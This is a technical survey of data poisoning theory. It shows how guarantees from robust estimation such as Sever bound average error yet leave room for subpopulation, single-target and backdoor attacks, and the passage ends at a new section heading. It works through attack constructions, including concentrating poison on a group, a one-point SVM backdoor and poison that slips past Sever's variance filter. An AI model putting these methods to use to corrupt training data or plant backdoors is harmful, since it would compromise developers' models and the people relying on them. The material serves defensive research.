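# Targeted and subpopulation poisoning: what bounds on average error do not protect

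## What robust estimation promises and what localized attackers want

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Robust estimation is the branch of statistics that designs learning procedures whose results stay close to correct when some of the data are bad, whatever the cause. It provides good bounds on how much an attacker who controls, say, one per cent of the training data can increase average error over a whole population. But many attackers want something narrower, such as a wrong prediction for one person or for one kind of email.

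A supervised model learns from a *training set* of $n$ examples. Each example pairs a description $x_i$ (say, the words in an email) with a label $y_i$ (spam or not spam). The model's adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, form a vector $w$ of length $d$. A *loss* $f_i(w)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $w$ does on example $i$, and training is a search for a $w$ that makes the average loss small. This search usually uses the *gradient* $\nabla f_i(w)$, the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter. The algorithm repeatedly moves $w$ a small step against the average gradient.

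The developer wants low loss on the training set only as a means to low *risk* $\overline{f}(w)$, the expected loss on a fresh example from the same population. The *excess risk* of a trained model $\hat w$ is $\overline{f}(\hat w)-\overline{f}(w^*)$, where $w^*$ is the best parameter vector in the model's class.

Outsiders can often get data into the training set. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers who put corrupted data on the web for a harvesting program to collect, and others who send it straight to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, so a handful of Reddit accounts was enough to contribute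 data.

### The contamination model

Proving anything about bad data requires specifying how much of it there is and what the adversary may do. The *contamination model* fixes the fraction $\varepsilon$ of bad points and assumes nothing else about them. It has a weaker and a stronger form.

The weaker form goes back to Peter Huber in 1964. Every training example comes from a mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P+\varepsilon\,Q,$$

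where $P$ is the clean distribution and $Q$ is anything at all. Huber's adversary only adds points, and, as the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes, does so without seeing the clean ones. In the stronger, *replacement* form, nature first draws $n$ clean examples. The adversary then inspects them and swaps up to $\varepsilon n$ of them for arbitrary points. This adversary can therefore delete as well as add, and can choose the deletions after looking: if the training set holds only a few examples of some rare kind, they can all go.

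Under either form, a constant $\varepsilon$ leaves an error that more data cannot remove, because the number of bad samples grows in proportion to the number of good ones. For this reason, the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls even Huber's version quite pessimistic. A *robust estimator* is a learning procedure with a proven upper bound on that error.

### Sever

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) proposed a procedure that wraps around an ordinary learner and makes it robust. It is a convenient example because it is general, fairly simple, and comes with both a theorem and experiments.

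Sever looks for outliers among the gradients because training points affect the parameters through their gradients. Discarding points with unusually long gradients is not a sufficient defence when $d$ is large. If the clean gradients have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, their typical length is about $\sigma\sqrt d$. An attacker can give every bad point a gradient of that length, all in the same direction, and no point will look unusual on its own. Together they shift the average gradient by about $\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt d$. With $d=5000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the shift is about $0.7\sigma$, enough to lead training to a quite different solution.

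What gives such points away is their agreement. Along the direction they share, they add about $\varepsilon\sigma^2 d$ to the variance, which in the same example is $50\sigma^2$ where clean data would show $\sigma^2$. Sever searches for a direction like this:

1. Fit the model to the current training set with the ordinary learner.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the fitted parameters and subtract the average gradient.
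3. Stack the results into a matrix and find its top singular vector $v$, the direction along which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by the squared length of its centred gradient along $v$.
5. If the variance along $v$ is below a threshold, stop and return the model. Otherwise remove high-scoring points and go back to the first step.

Diakonikolas and colleagues analyse a version of Sever with a random removal step. It draws a cutoff uniformly between zero and the highest score and drops every point at or above it, so a point's chance of removal is proportional to its score. This can also remove clean points, but the proof shows that, on average, each round removes at least as many bad points as clean ones, and that with probability at least 9/10 the whole run discards no more than $11\varepsilon n$ points.

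Stopping at low variance limits how far the surviving bad points can shift the average gradient. If they make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ and sit at distance $a$ from the clean average along some direction, they shift it by roughly $\varepsilon a$ and add roughly $\varepsilon a^2$ to the variance. If the variance is at most a constant times $\sigma^2$, then $a$ is at most a constant times $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the shift is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. This bound does not depend on the dimension. In the example above, the scale of the harm falls from $0.7\sigma$ to $0.1\sigma$, ignoring constants.

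The theorem itself needs two conditions. There must be a set of at least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ good points and a number $\sigma>0$ such that, at every allowed $w$,

- the covariance matrix of the good points' gradients is at most $\sigma^2 I$, meaning that their variance along any direction is at most $\sigma^2$;
- the average gradient of the good points lies within $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the true population gradient $\nabla\overline f(w)$.

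Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a $(\gamma+O(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon))$-approximate critical point of $\overline f$. A *$\gamma$-approximate critical point* is a point where the function decreases no faster than $\gamma$ in any permitted direction. The $\gamma$ in the bound is the ordinary learner's imprecision, which is present even without poison. The $O(\cdot)$ notation hides a constant that does not depend on $d$, $n$ or $\varepsilon$.

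Being at a nearly flat spot says little about the risk if the loss surface has many flat spots, as it does for neural networks. Convex losses, whose surface is a single bowl, allow more. For them the excess risk is $O((\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon+\gamma)\,r)$, where $r$ is the radius of the allowed parameter region. The best case is a *strongly convex* risk, one that curves upward at least as fast as a parabola. Its strong convexity parameter $\xi$ is the largest number for which

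$$\overline f(w)\;\ge\;\overline f(w_0)+\langle w-w_0,\nabla\overline f(w_0)\rangle+\tfrac{\xi}{2}\,\|w-w_0\|^2\quad\text{for all } w,w_0 .$$

On such a bowl, a point where the slope is $g$ lies at most $g^2/(2\xi)$ above the bottom. Substituting $g=O(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon)$ gives an excess risk of $O(\varepsilon\sigma^2/\xi)$, plus a term $O(\gamma^2/\xi)$ for the learner's imprecision. Diakonikolas and colleagues also call Sever repeatedly on shrinking regions, which bounds the distance between the learned and best parameters by $O((\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon+\gamma)/\xi)$ if $\xi$ is not too small. Each of these guarantees limits an *aggregate error*, a single number for the whole model.

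Later work has tidied up the theory and shown how far it can go. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, split the excess risk into the part that corruption causes and the ordinary statistical error that would be there anyway. With $D$ for the diameter of the parameter region, their algorithm achieves, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\underbrace{D\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}_{\text{corruption}}\;+\;\underbrace{D\sigma\sqrt{d/n}}_{\text{statistical error}}$$

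for convex risks, and they prove that no algorithm can do better on every such problem. So the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is not a weakness peculiar to Sever. The formula also shows where the dimension went: the corruption term is free of it, but the number of examples needed before that term dominates grows as $d/\varepsilon$. Sever needs more than that, and Gao and colleagues found an error in the original calculation of how much more.

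### A success against spam poisoning

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on emails from the Enron corporation, with 4137 training messages, 1035 test messages and 5116 features. They trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, and poisoned its training data using the method of Koh and Steinhardt (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. This method clusters bad points together and optimizes them to evade outlier detectors while raising the overall test error. Against common detectors, 3% of poison raised the error on Enron spam from 3% to 24%.

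At 1% corruption (about forty added messages), Sever's error under the worst attack was 7.34%, compared with 3% on clean data. The competing defences, which filtered by measures such as distance from the mean, loss or gradient length, had errors between 13.4% and 20.5%. Sever thus prevented most of the damage, though its error still more than doubled.

At 3% corruption, the worst-case error was 13.53% because Sever could not detect some of the poison points in the first round. The model classified these points correctly, so their gradients were zero. They became misclassified, and therefore detectable, only after Sever had removed other outliers and refitted the model. Two rounds of filtering were too few for six of the attacks, and a third round reduced the error on all six to 7.4% or less.

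This is evidence about the method but only loosely tests the theorem. The experiments used a simpler filter, which removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring points for a fixed number of rounds, and the attacker could only add points. Enron also has more features than training messages, which makes the statistical term in Gao and colleagues' worst-case formula much larger than the corruption term at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The good result is therefore probably due partly to the data being easier than the worst case.

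### Four kinds of attack

The spam attack tried to make the filter worse for everybody. To describe other aims, Jagielski and colleagues separate the inputs on which the attacker wants mistakes from the inputs that should keep working. Write $A(D)$ for the model that learner $A$ produces from clean data $D$, and $A(D\cup D_p)$ for the model it produces once the attacker has added the poison $D_p$. A *filter function* $\mathcal F$ marks the attacked inputs with 1 and all others with 0. The *target damage* is the rise in error on the attacked inputs:

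$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathbf 1\{A(D\cup D_p)(x)\ne y\}-\mathbf 1\{A(D)(x)\ne y\}\;\big|\;\mathcal F(x)=1\big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the population, and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The *collateral damage* is the same expression with $\mathcal F(x)=0$, which is the rise in error on everything else. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 5% of invoices before the attack and 65% afterwards, while its error on other mail goes from 3% to 3.5%. The target damage is 60 percentage points, and the collateral damage is 0.5 percentage points.

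If the filter function marks a natural subset of the population, such as all invoices, the attack is a *subpopulation attack*. The attacker succeeds only if the damage extends to members of the subset that the attacker has never seen, so Jagielski and colleagues measure the damage on held-out test data. A simple way to make the poison is *label flipping*, in which the attacker adds examples from the subset to the training set with a wrong label.

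If the subset shrinks to one point, there is nothing to average, because the model gets that input either right or wrong. This is a *single-target attack*, and the attacker has to know the input in advance, for example one particular email that must reach the inbox. If the subset is instead the whole population, the target damage is the rise in overall error, and no other inputs remain on which to measure collateral damage. This is an *availability attack*. Goldblum and colleagues recount an early example against the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sent spam full of words common in legitimate mail, and the filter learned to treat legitimate mail as spam.

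*Trigger attacks*, or backdoors, differ slightly from this scheme because the attacked inputs are ordinary inputs with a pattern added, such as an odd phrase or a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker picks the pattern and uses poisoned training data to make the model give a chosen answer whenever it appears. The attacker wants the model to keep working on all unaltered inputs.

| Attack | Where the attacker wants errors | What should stay intact | What the attacker needs besides poison |
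|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | The whole population | Nothing | Nothing further |
| Single-target | One input | All other inputs | Advance knowledge of that input |
| Subpopulation | A natural subset, unseen members included | The rest of the population | A way to pick out the subset |
| Trigger | Any input carrying the pattern | All inputs without it | The power to add the pattern at test time |

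Papers define "targeted" differently. Jagielski and colleagues use it for attacks on one input or a small fixed set, whereas the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also uses it for subpopulation attacks. The last three rows of the table are all *localized attacks*, in which keeping collateral damage low is part of the attacker's aim.

This also makes localized attacks hard to notice. According to the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency, NIST (2025), a developer can usually detect availability poisoning from ordinary performance figures such as accuracy. A localized attack that goes as planned leaves those figures nearly unchanged. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes triggered inputs as a subpopulation that the adversary constructs, and if such inputs never occur naturally, the risk $\overline f$ gives them no weight and so does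 not reflect errors on them.

Sever's guarantee works well against an availability attacker because it bounds average loss. For a support vector machine, the loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so a low average loss forces a low overall error rate. The subpopulation attacker of Jagielski and colleagues is formally weaker than the one Sever's theorem allows for, because they can only add points and never see the training data. Where the theorem's conditions hold, its bound on average loss also holds under a subpopulation attack. Yet when Jagielski and colleagues tested Sever against their attacks, they found clear limits to its protection.

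## How a small average error leaves room for a large error in one place

Sever's bound on average loss can hold even when predictions for one small group of inputs become far worse. How much worse they can get depends on the fraction of the population the attacker targets and on whether the guarantee limits the average loss or the parameters.

### Small subpopulations

Take a subpopulation that makes up a share $p$ of the population. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the expected loss of the trained model at input $x$ minus the expected loss of the best model $w^*$ there. The average of $\Delta$ over the population is the excess risk, $R$ for short, and it splits in two:

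$$R=p\;\mathbb E[\Delta\mid\text{inside}]+(1-p)\;\mathbb E[\Delta\mid\text{outside}].$$

If $\Delta$ is never negative, the outside part can only add to $R$, and therefore

$$\mathbb E[\Delta\mid\text{inside}]\;\le\;\frac{R}{p}.$$

An overall excess risk of half a percentage point allows an excess risk of 50 percentage points in a subpopulation that makes up 1% of the population. If the subpopulation makes up only 0.5%, every prediction in it can be wrong.

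If the hidden constants in Sever's guarantees are 1 and the loss runs from 0 to 1, the excess risk for convex risks is at most about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. With 1% poison, this bound is 0.1, which places no useful limit on the loss in any group smaller than a tenth of the population. For strongly convex risks, the bound is of order $\varepsilon$, so the bound within a group that makes up a share $p$ of the population is $\varepsilon/p$. This exceeds the maximum loss of 1 whenever the group's share of the population is smaller than the poison's share of the training set.

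The condition that $\Delta$ is never negative holds if $w^*$ is already the best possible predictor at each input. In linear regression where the true relationship is linear, for instance, the excess squared loss at $x$ is $((\hat w-w^*)\cdot x)^2$. Real models are usually compromises, though. A linear spam filter may have to give up some accuracy on ordinary mail in order to handle invoices, and poison that makes it give up on invoices can improve it everywhere else. If the average gain outside the subpopulation is $g$, the excess inside is

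$$\frac{R+(1-p)\,g}{p}.$$

With $p=1\%$, a gain of 0.2 points elsewhere hides about 20 points of harm, even if the overall excess risk is zero.

Whether a model can concentrate all its excess loss on one group depends on its features. Suppose a linear regression has a feature that equals 1 for emails containing the word "invoice" and 0 for all others. Raising that feature's weight by $t$ shifts the prediction on every invoice email by $t$ and leaves all other predictions unchanged. The excess squared loss is $pt^2$ overall and $t^2$ on invoice emails, so the loss on those emails reaches the limit $R/p$. If no combination of features isolates the subpopulation, some of the excess loss falls on other inputs. Jagielski and colleagues therefore advise the attacker to pick a subpopulation that the model can separate from the rest.

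The same split applies to their two measures of harm:

$$\text{change in overall error}=p\times\text{target damage}+(1-p)\times\text{collateral damage}.$$

With $p=1\%$, target damage of 70 points and collateral damage of 0.2 points, the overall error rises by $0.7+0.198$, or about 0.9 points. Sever's error on Enron spam rose by more than 4 points under the worst attack with 1% poison, and Sever could fairly report that as a success. Yet a 4-point rise could come entirely from misclassifying every message in a category that makes up 4% of the mail.

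Small groups are also cheap to attack. Define the *poisoning ratio* $\rho$ as the number of poison points divided by the number of clean training points in the attacked subpopulation. If poison makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training set and the attacker puts all of it into the subpopulation, then

$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p}\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

In the invoice regression, if the attacker adds invoices whose labels are too high by $s$, least squares fits the invoice weight to a mix of correct and poisoned labels in the proportion $p$ to $\varepsilon$. The prediction on invoices therefore rises by $\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,s$, which is half of $s$ when the poison and the subpopulation are each 1% of the data. If the attacker spread the same poison evenly over all kinds of mail, predictions would rise by only 1% of $s$.

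In one attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Jagielski and colleagues produced an error of 74% on one subpopulation with 126 poison points and 25,000 clean training images. The poison points equalled about 0.5% of the clean images. If the subpopulation made up 1% of the clean images, there would be about one poison point for every two clean images in it.

At $\rho=1$ the good and bad labels in the group are equally common, and a learner without outside information cannot tell which are which. An adversary who can replace points as well as add them needs only half as much poison to make them equally common, $\varepsilon=p/2$, and at $\varepsilon=p$ can replace all the clean examples in the group.

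### One input known in advance

A single input has practically no share of the population, so $R/p$ puts no limit on the error there. A bound on the parameters does. If the learned parameters lie within distance $r$ of $w^*$, then

$$|\hat w\cdot x-w^*\cdot x|\;\le\;r\,\|x\|,$$

with equality when the error vector $\hat w-w^*$ points along $x$. For an input with $d$ independent features of variance 1, the length $\|x\|$ is about $\sqrt d$. With 10,000 features, a parameter error of $r$ thus permits a prediction error of about $100r$.

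For most inputs this is far too pessimistic. If the model is fixed before a fresh Gaussian input is drawn, the prediction error is normally distributed with standard deviation $r$ and exceeds $5r$ less than once in a million draws. An attacker instead picks the target $x_0$ first, then chooses poison that pushes the parameters in the direction of $x_0$. A guarantee about average error ensures only that every model within distance $r$ of $w^*$ does well on nearly all inputs, and for every input there is still some model within that distance that does badly on it.

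In least squares, a small amount of poison is enough to produce this alignment. Suppose the labels are $y=w^*\cdot x$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the features are *isotropic Gaussian*, meaning independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. There are $d=10{,}000$ features and enough clean data that least squares would return almost exactly $w^*$ without the poison. The attacker picks a target $x_0$ with $\|x_0\|=100$, a typical length for these inputs. They add copies of $x_0$ equal in number to a fraction $c=0.001$ of the clean data, each with a label $s$ above the clean prediction $w^*\cdot x_0$.

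Write $\delta=\hat w-w^*$. Up to a constant, and per clean example, least squares minimizes

$$\|\delta\|^2+c\,(x_0\cdot\delta-s)^2 .$$

Any part of $\delta$ at right angles to $x_0$ would raise the first term without lowering the second, so $\delta=a\,x_0$ for some number $a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a+c\,(a\|x_0\|^2-s)=0$, and hence

$$x_0\cdot\delta=\frac{c\|x_0\|^2}{1+c\|x_0\|^2}\,s=\frac{10}{11}\,s\approx0.91\,s,\qquad \|\delta\|=\frac{0.91\,s}{100}\approx0.0091\,s .$$

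The prediction at the target moves nearly all the way to the attacker's label, while the parameters barely move. The formula is the same as for the invoices, with $c\|x_0\|^2=10$ in place of $\rho$. One poison point per thousand outweighs the clean data ten to one in the direction of $x_0$, because $x_0$ has a squared length of 10,000 and a clean input typically has a squared component of about 1 in that direction.

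Now take $s=\sigma$, so that the false label looks like an ordinary noisy one. The parameters move by $0.0091\sigma$, and the mean squared error on clean data rises by less than one part in ten thousand. For linear regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that Sever's parameter error is $O(\sqrt\varepsilon)$ when the noise has variance 1, which is $O(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon)$ in general. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a constant of 1, the bound allows any parameters within $0.032\sigma$ of $w^*$. The attacked parameters are well inside this ball, and would stay inside if the attacker raised $s$ to $3.4\sigma$. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) gives the same form of bound with an extra factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$, so its ball is about three times as wide.

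This calculation proves that the guarantee can't rule out the attacked parameters, but it is for ordinary least squares, so it doesn't prove that Sever would return them. The analysed version of Sever might well leave the poison in place. At the least-squares solution, each copy of $x_0$ has a gradient of length $9.1\sigma$, against roughly $100\sigma$ for a clean point. Together the copies raise the variance of the gradients along $x_0$ from $\sigma^2$ to about $1.08\sigma^2$, and Sever stops filtering once the variance is within a constant factor of its value on clean data. The simpler filter from the experiments, which always removes some points, might catch the copies. A search for duplicates would too, but an attacker could vary the copies a little to avoid it.

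Ordinary sampling error with a million clean examples would shift the parameters by about $0.1\sigma$, some ten times as far as the poison does. But it would shift the prediction at $x_0$ by only about $0.1\sigma$, a ninth as much as the poison does, because sampling error shifts the parameters in a random direction.

### How much of this no estimator can avoid

A parameter guarantee of radius $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ permits an error at $x_0$ of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, or $3.2\sigma$ in the example. A better estimator or a better proof might lower this bound. To find out how much of the error is unavoidable, one can look for two different true parameter values that the attacker can make indistinguishable.

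Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of clean data under two parameter vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$. Their *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Suppose it equals $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. If $P_1$ is the truth, the attacker adds poison exactly where $P_2$ has more probability than $P_1$, and fills the gap. If $P_2$ is the truth, they do the reverse. In both cases the training data follow the distribution

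$$(1-\varepsilon)\max(P_1,P_2).$$

The learner sees the same data in both cases, so no amount of data will help. In one of the two cases, its prediction at $x_0$ must be off by at least half the difference between $w_1\cdot x_0$ and $w_2\cdot x_0$.

What remains is to see how far apart $w_1$ and $w_2$ can be. At a given input $x$, the two label distributions are normal curves whose centres differ by $|(w_1-w_2)\cdot x|$, and for small differences their total variation distance is this number divided by $\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}$. Averaging over Gaussian inputs gives $\|w_1-w_2\|/(\pi\sigma)$. The attacker can therefore hide a parameter difference of about $\pi\sigma\varepsilon$, and can point it along $x_0$. Every estimator then has an error at $x_0$ of at least about

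$$\tfrac{\pi}{2}\,\sigma\varepsilon\,\|x_0\|\approx1.6\,\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt d$$

in one of the two cases. This holds even for an estimator built with full knowledge of which input is under attack.

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) uses this construction for the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, where the unavoidable error is about $1.25\varepsilon$. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) states the argument for a general loss, so the loss can be the error at $x_0$. In *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018), Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart report the matching lower bound for regression parameters, which is of order $\sigma\varepsilon$ even with unlimited data.

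The table compares the three quantities for $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a target of typical length $\sqrt d$, with the unknown constant in the guarantee set to 1.

| Features $d$ | Error at $x_0$ that a radius of $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ permits | Shift from the least-squares attack with $s=\sigma$ | Error that no estimator can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10σ | 0.01σ | 0.005σ |
| 100 | 0.32σ | 0.09σ | 0.016σ |
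| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 0.91σ | 0.16σ |
| 1,000,000 | 32σ | 1.0σ | 1.6σ |

At 10,000 features, then, most of the error the guarantee permits is slack. (The attack in the last row falls below the unavoidable error only because its labels are just one $\sigma$ too high.) Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart also have an efficient algorithm that removes much of the slack when the features are Gaussian with a known covariance. It reduces the parameter error to order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which corresponds to $0.7\sigma$ at $x_0$, ignoring constants. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) also removes the logarithm, but for Huber's weaker adversary.

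These results depend heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Under the weaker conditions of Sever's theorem, the optimality result of Gao and colleagues means that no algorithm can beat $\sqrt\varepsilon$ on every problem. Even with Gaussian features, computation is an obstacle if the learner doesn't know their covariance. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart studied *statistical query* algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages and include the robust high-dimensional methods of the time. With substantially fewer than about $d^2$ examples (a hundred million for 10,000 features), no such algorithm can guarantee an error much below $\sqrt\varepsilon$ unless it makes exponentially many queries.

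The lower bound assumes that the attacker chooses both the inputs and the labels of the poison points. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) considers an attacker who can corrupt only the labels. In that setting, the error can in principle go to zero with more data even if the corrupted fraction stays constant, although there is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm achieves this improvement. Someone who can upload whole documents or emails controls the inputs too, so the bound still applies to most poisoning.

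According to *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020), every algorithm for contaminated regression has an average squared prediction error of at least order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\sigma\varepsilon$ after taking the square root. At a target $x_0$ that the attacker picked in advance, the unavoidable error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Even an estimator with the best possible average error can therefore be wrong by order $\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt d$ at $x_0$.

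### Inputs that carry a trigger

Triggered inputs that never occur naturally give the attacker a group with $p=0$, so errors on them do not add to the clean risk.

This still requires a model with room for the extra behaviour. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) states this condition exactly for classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. It defines the *memorization capacity* of a learning problem as the largest number of separate sets of inputs on which some classifier in the class can give arbitrary answers while still being correct on clean data with probability 1. In their framework, a trigger attack exists if and only if this capacity is at least one, counting only sets of inputs that the permitted triggers can produce.

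If the clean data fill only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier has capacity at least $d-s$. The attacker doesn't need to know which directions the data leave unused, because a random direction works with high probability when $d$ is sufficiently larger than $s$.

In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the number of poison points sufficient for a backdoor depends on the VC dimension $v$, a measure of how many labellings a model class can produce, and on how reliable the backdoor should be, but not on the amount of clean data. For a linear filter with 5,000 features and a backdoor that works 90% of the time, the formula gives around 50,000 poison emails, ignoring constant factors. That many are not always necessary, since Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) show in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poison point can be enough.

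Their cleanest case is a linear classifier and a direction $u$ (a unit vector) along which every clean input is zero, such as a pixel that is always black. The learner minimizes $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ plus $C$ times the total hinge loss, the loss of a support vector machine. The attacker adds one point $ru$ with label $+1$. Split the parameters into $w=w_b+au$, with $w_b$ at right angles to $u$. The clean points depend only on $w_b$ and the poison point depends only on $a$, so the objective falls apart into two separate problems:

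$$\Big[\tfrac12\|w_b\|^2+C\sum_{\text{clean}}\max(0,\,1-y_i\,w_b\cdot x_i)\Big]+\Big[\tfrac12a^2+C\max(0,\,1-ar)\Big].$$

The first bracket is what the learner would have minimized without poison, so the solution $w_b$ is the clean classifier and predictions on clean inputs don't change. The second bracket has its minimum at $a=1/r$ if $r$ is larger than $1/\sqrt C$. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds $\alpha ru$ to an input at test time, which raises its score by $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the classifier labels any input positive.

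Bounds on parameter error don't help much here. The parameters move by only $1/r$, so a longer poison point changes them less. Sever's bounds on parameter distance also require a strongly convex risk, but the clean risk is flat along an unused direction.

If the clean data use the attack direction, Peinemann and colleagues can still create a working backdoor with one point, but in their worst-case formula the required length of that point grows with the size of the training set. They don't settle whether ordinary outlier detection would find the point, though in some cases it surely would.

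Triggers that resemble some clean inputs are an intermediate case. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) bounds the risk on clean and on triggered inputs when an attacker shifts a random fraction of the training inputs by a fixed vector and relabels them. The increase in clean risk has an upper bound that depends on how much clean data extends far in the direction of the shift, and a lower bound that depends on how dense the clean data are around the place where the shifted inputs land. The attack therefore shows up in clean risk to the extent that clean inputs lie near triggered ones.

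They call an attack successful if, as the amount of data grows, the risks on both kinds of input shrink as fast as the risk of an unpoisoned model. When each class is Gaussian, the best shift points in the direction of least variance, and its length has to grow like $\sqrt{\ln n}$. This growth is slow, since going from ten thousand examples to a hundred million lengthens the shift by about 40%. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a shift of any length along it succeeds. A small simulation by Wang and colleagues, with 100 training points of which 20% were poison, also found that the trigger worked most reliably when the shift ran along the axis of least variance. The theorems take the poisoned fraction as fixed, so they don't cover what happens as it shrinks towards zero.

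### When an aggregate bound is enough

A bound on average error protects large groups, as long as gains elsewhere don't offset their losses. If the excess risk $R$ is half a percentage point, the error on half of the population can rise by at most one point. More generally, if a developer can tolerate an extra error of $t$ in any group, every group that makes up at least $R/t$ of the population stays within that tolerance.

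Low dimension protects single inputs, provided $\varepsilon d$ is much smaller than 1. In the table, a regression with ten features and 0.1% poison has a limit of $0.10\sigma$ at a typical input, whatever poison the attacker chooses. The limit grows with $\|x_0\|$, so an input with an unusually large norm is more exposed.

Classification adds some safety because only the sign of the score $x\cdot w$ matters. If the clean score satisfies

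$$|x\cdot w^*|>r\,\|x\|,$$

no model within distance $r$ of $w^*$ can give $x$ a different label. How many inputs have such a wide margin depends on how strong the signal is. Take $r=0.032$ and 10,000 isotropic Gaussian features, so that the score must exceed about 3.2. If $\|w^*\|=10$, about 75% of inputs qualify. If $\|w^*\|=1$, only about 0.2% do. To use this test a developer also needs an actual value for $r$, and a theorem that ends in $O(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon)$ doesn't supply one.

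A learner can also use margins to detect triggers. Manoj and Blum consider clean data that a linear classifier separates with a wide margin, and an attacker who changes an input by no more than that margin. With enough clean and enough poisoned examples, no classifier with a suitably limited parameter length can fit all of them with the required margin. The learner can tell from this failure that something is wrong.

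Dense clean data also help, but only partly. Manoj and Blum show that the memorization capacity is zero for linear classifiers through the origin if the clean data cover every part of a convex region. Two such classifiers that disagree anywhere inside the region disagree on a whole wedge, and some clean inputs fall into that wedge. This rules out a trigger attack with no effect on clean error, but not one with a tiny effect, because the wedge may contain very little of the population. For a more flexible class, even full coverage isn't sufficient. In their example, a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 can switch its answer more often than the truth requires, so it can be wrong at isolated points, which have probability zero even though the clean data are spread evenly over the whole interval.

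A bound that holds at every input covers any target, and it also covers triggers if those inputs include triggered ones. Such bounds must be weaker than bounds on the average. In the regression example, the lowest possible bound at a typical input is about $1.6\,\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt d$, compared with $1.6\,\sigma\varepsilon$ for the root-mean-square error over the population. Learning theorists have worked out the corresponding rates for classifiers when the attacker knows the target.

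## What learning theory proves when the attacker knows the target

Most of the theory of single-target attacks on classifiers is about one game:

1. Nature draws $n$ training examples and one test example $(x,y)$, all independently, from a population $\mathcal D$.
2. The attacker looks at everything and replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of the training examples.
3. The learner trains on the altered set $S'$ without knowing which input is the target.
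4. The attacker wins if the trained model gives $x$ any label other than $y$.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, call the attacker's chance of winning the *adversarial risk*. For a learner $A$ it is

$$\Pr_{S,(x,y)}\big[\text{some } S' \text{ within } \varepsilon n \text{ replacements of } S \text{ has } A(S')(x)\ne y\big].$$

The attacker may use a different $S'$ for every test point. An adversarial risk of 10% therefore means the attacker could cause errors on a tenth of test points by attacking each one separately, with the full budget and a new training run each time. A single poisoned model may be wrong on far fewer points.

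For comparison, suppose the attacker must choose the poison before seeing the test point. The learner can then pick the classifier $\hat h$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the poisoned training set. Replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples changes any classifier's training error by at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, this lowers the training error of $\hat h$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises that of the best classifier by $\varepsilon$, so the excess error of $\hat h$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, plus a sampling error that vanishes with more data.

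Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that no learner can improve on the order of this bound under *malicious noise*, where each example independently comes under the adversary's control with probability $\varepsilon$. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017) explain in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* that Kearns and Li's adversary supplies wrong labels at exactly the rate that makes two candidate classifiers indistinguishable.

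The VC dimension $v$ of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with 99 features and an offset, for example, have $v=100$. In the untargeted setting, $v$ affects how much data the learner needs, but it does not appear in $2\varepsilon$. When the attacker knows the target, the error also depends on $v$.

### Small budgets and fixed fractions

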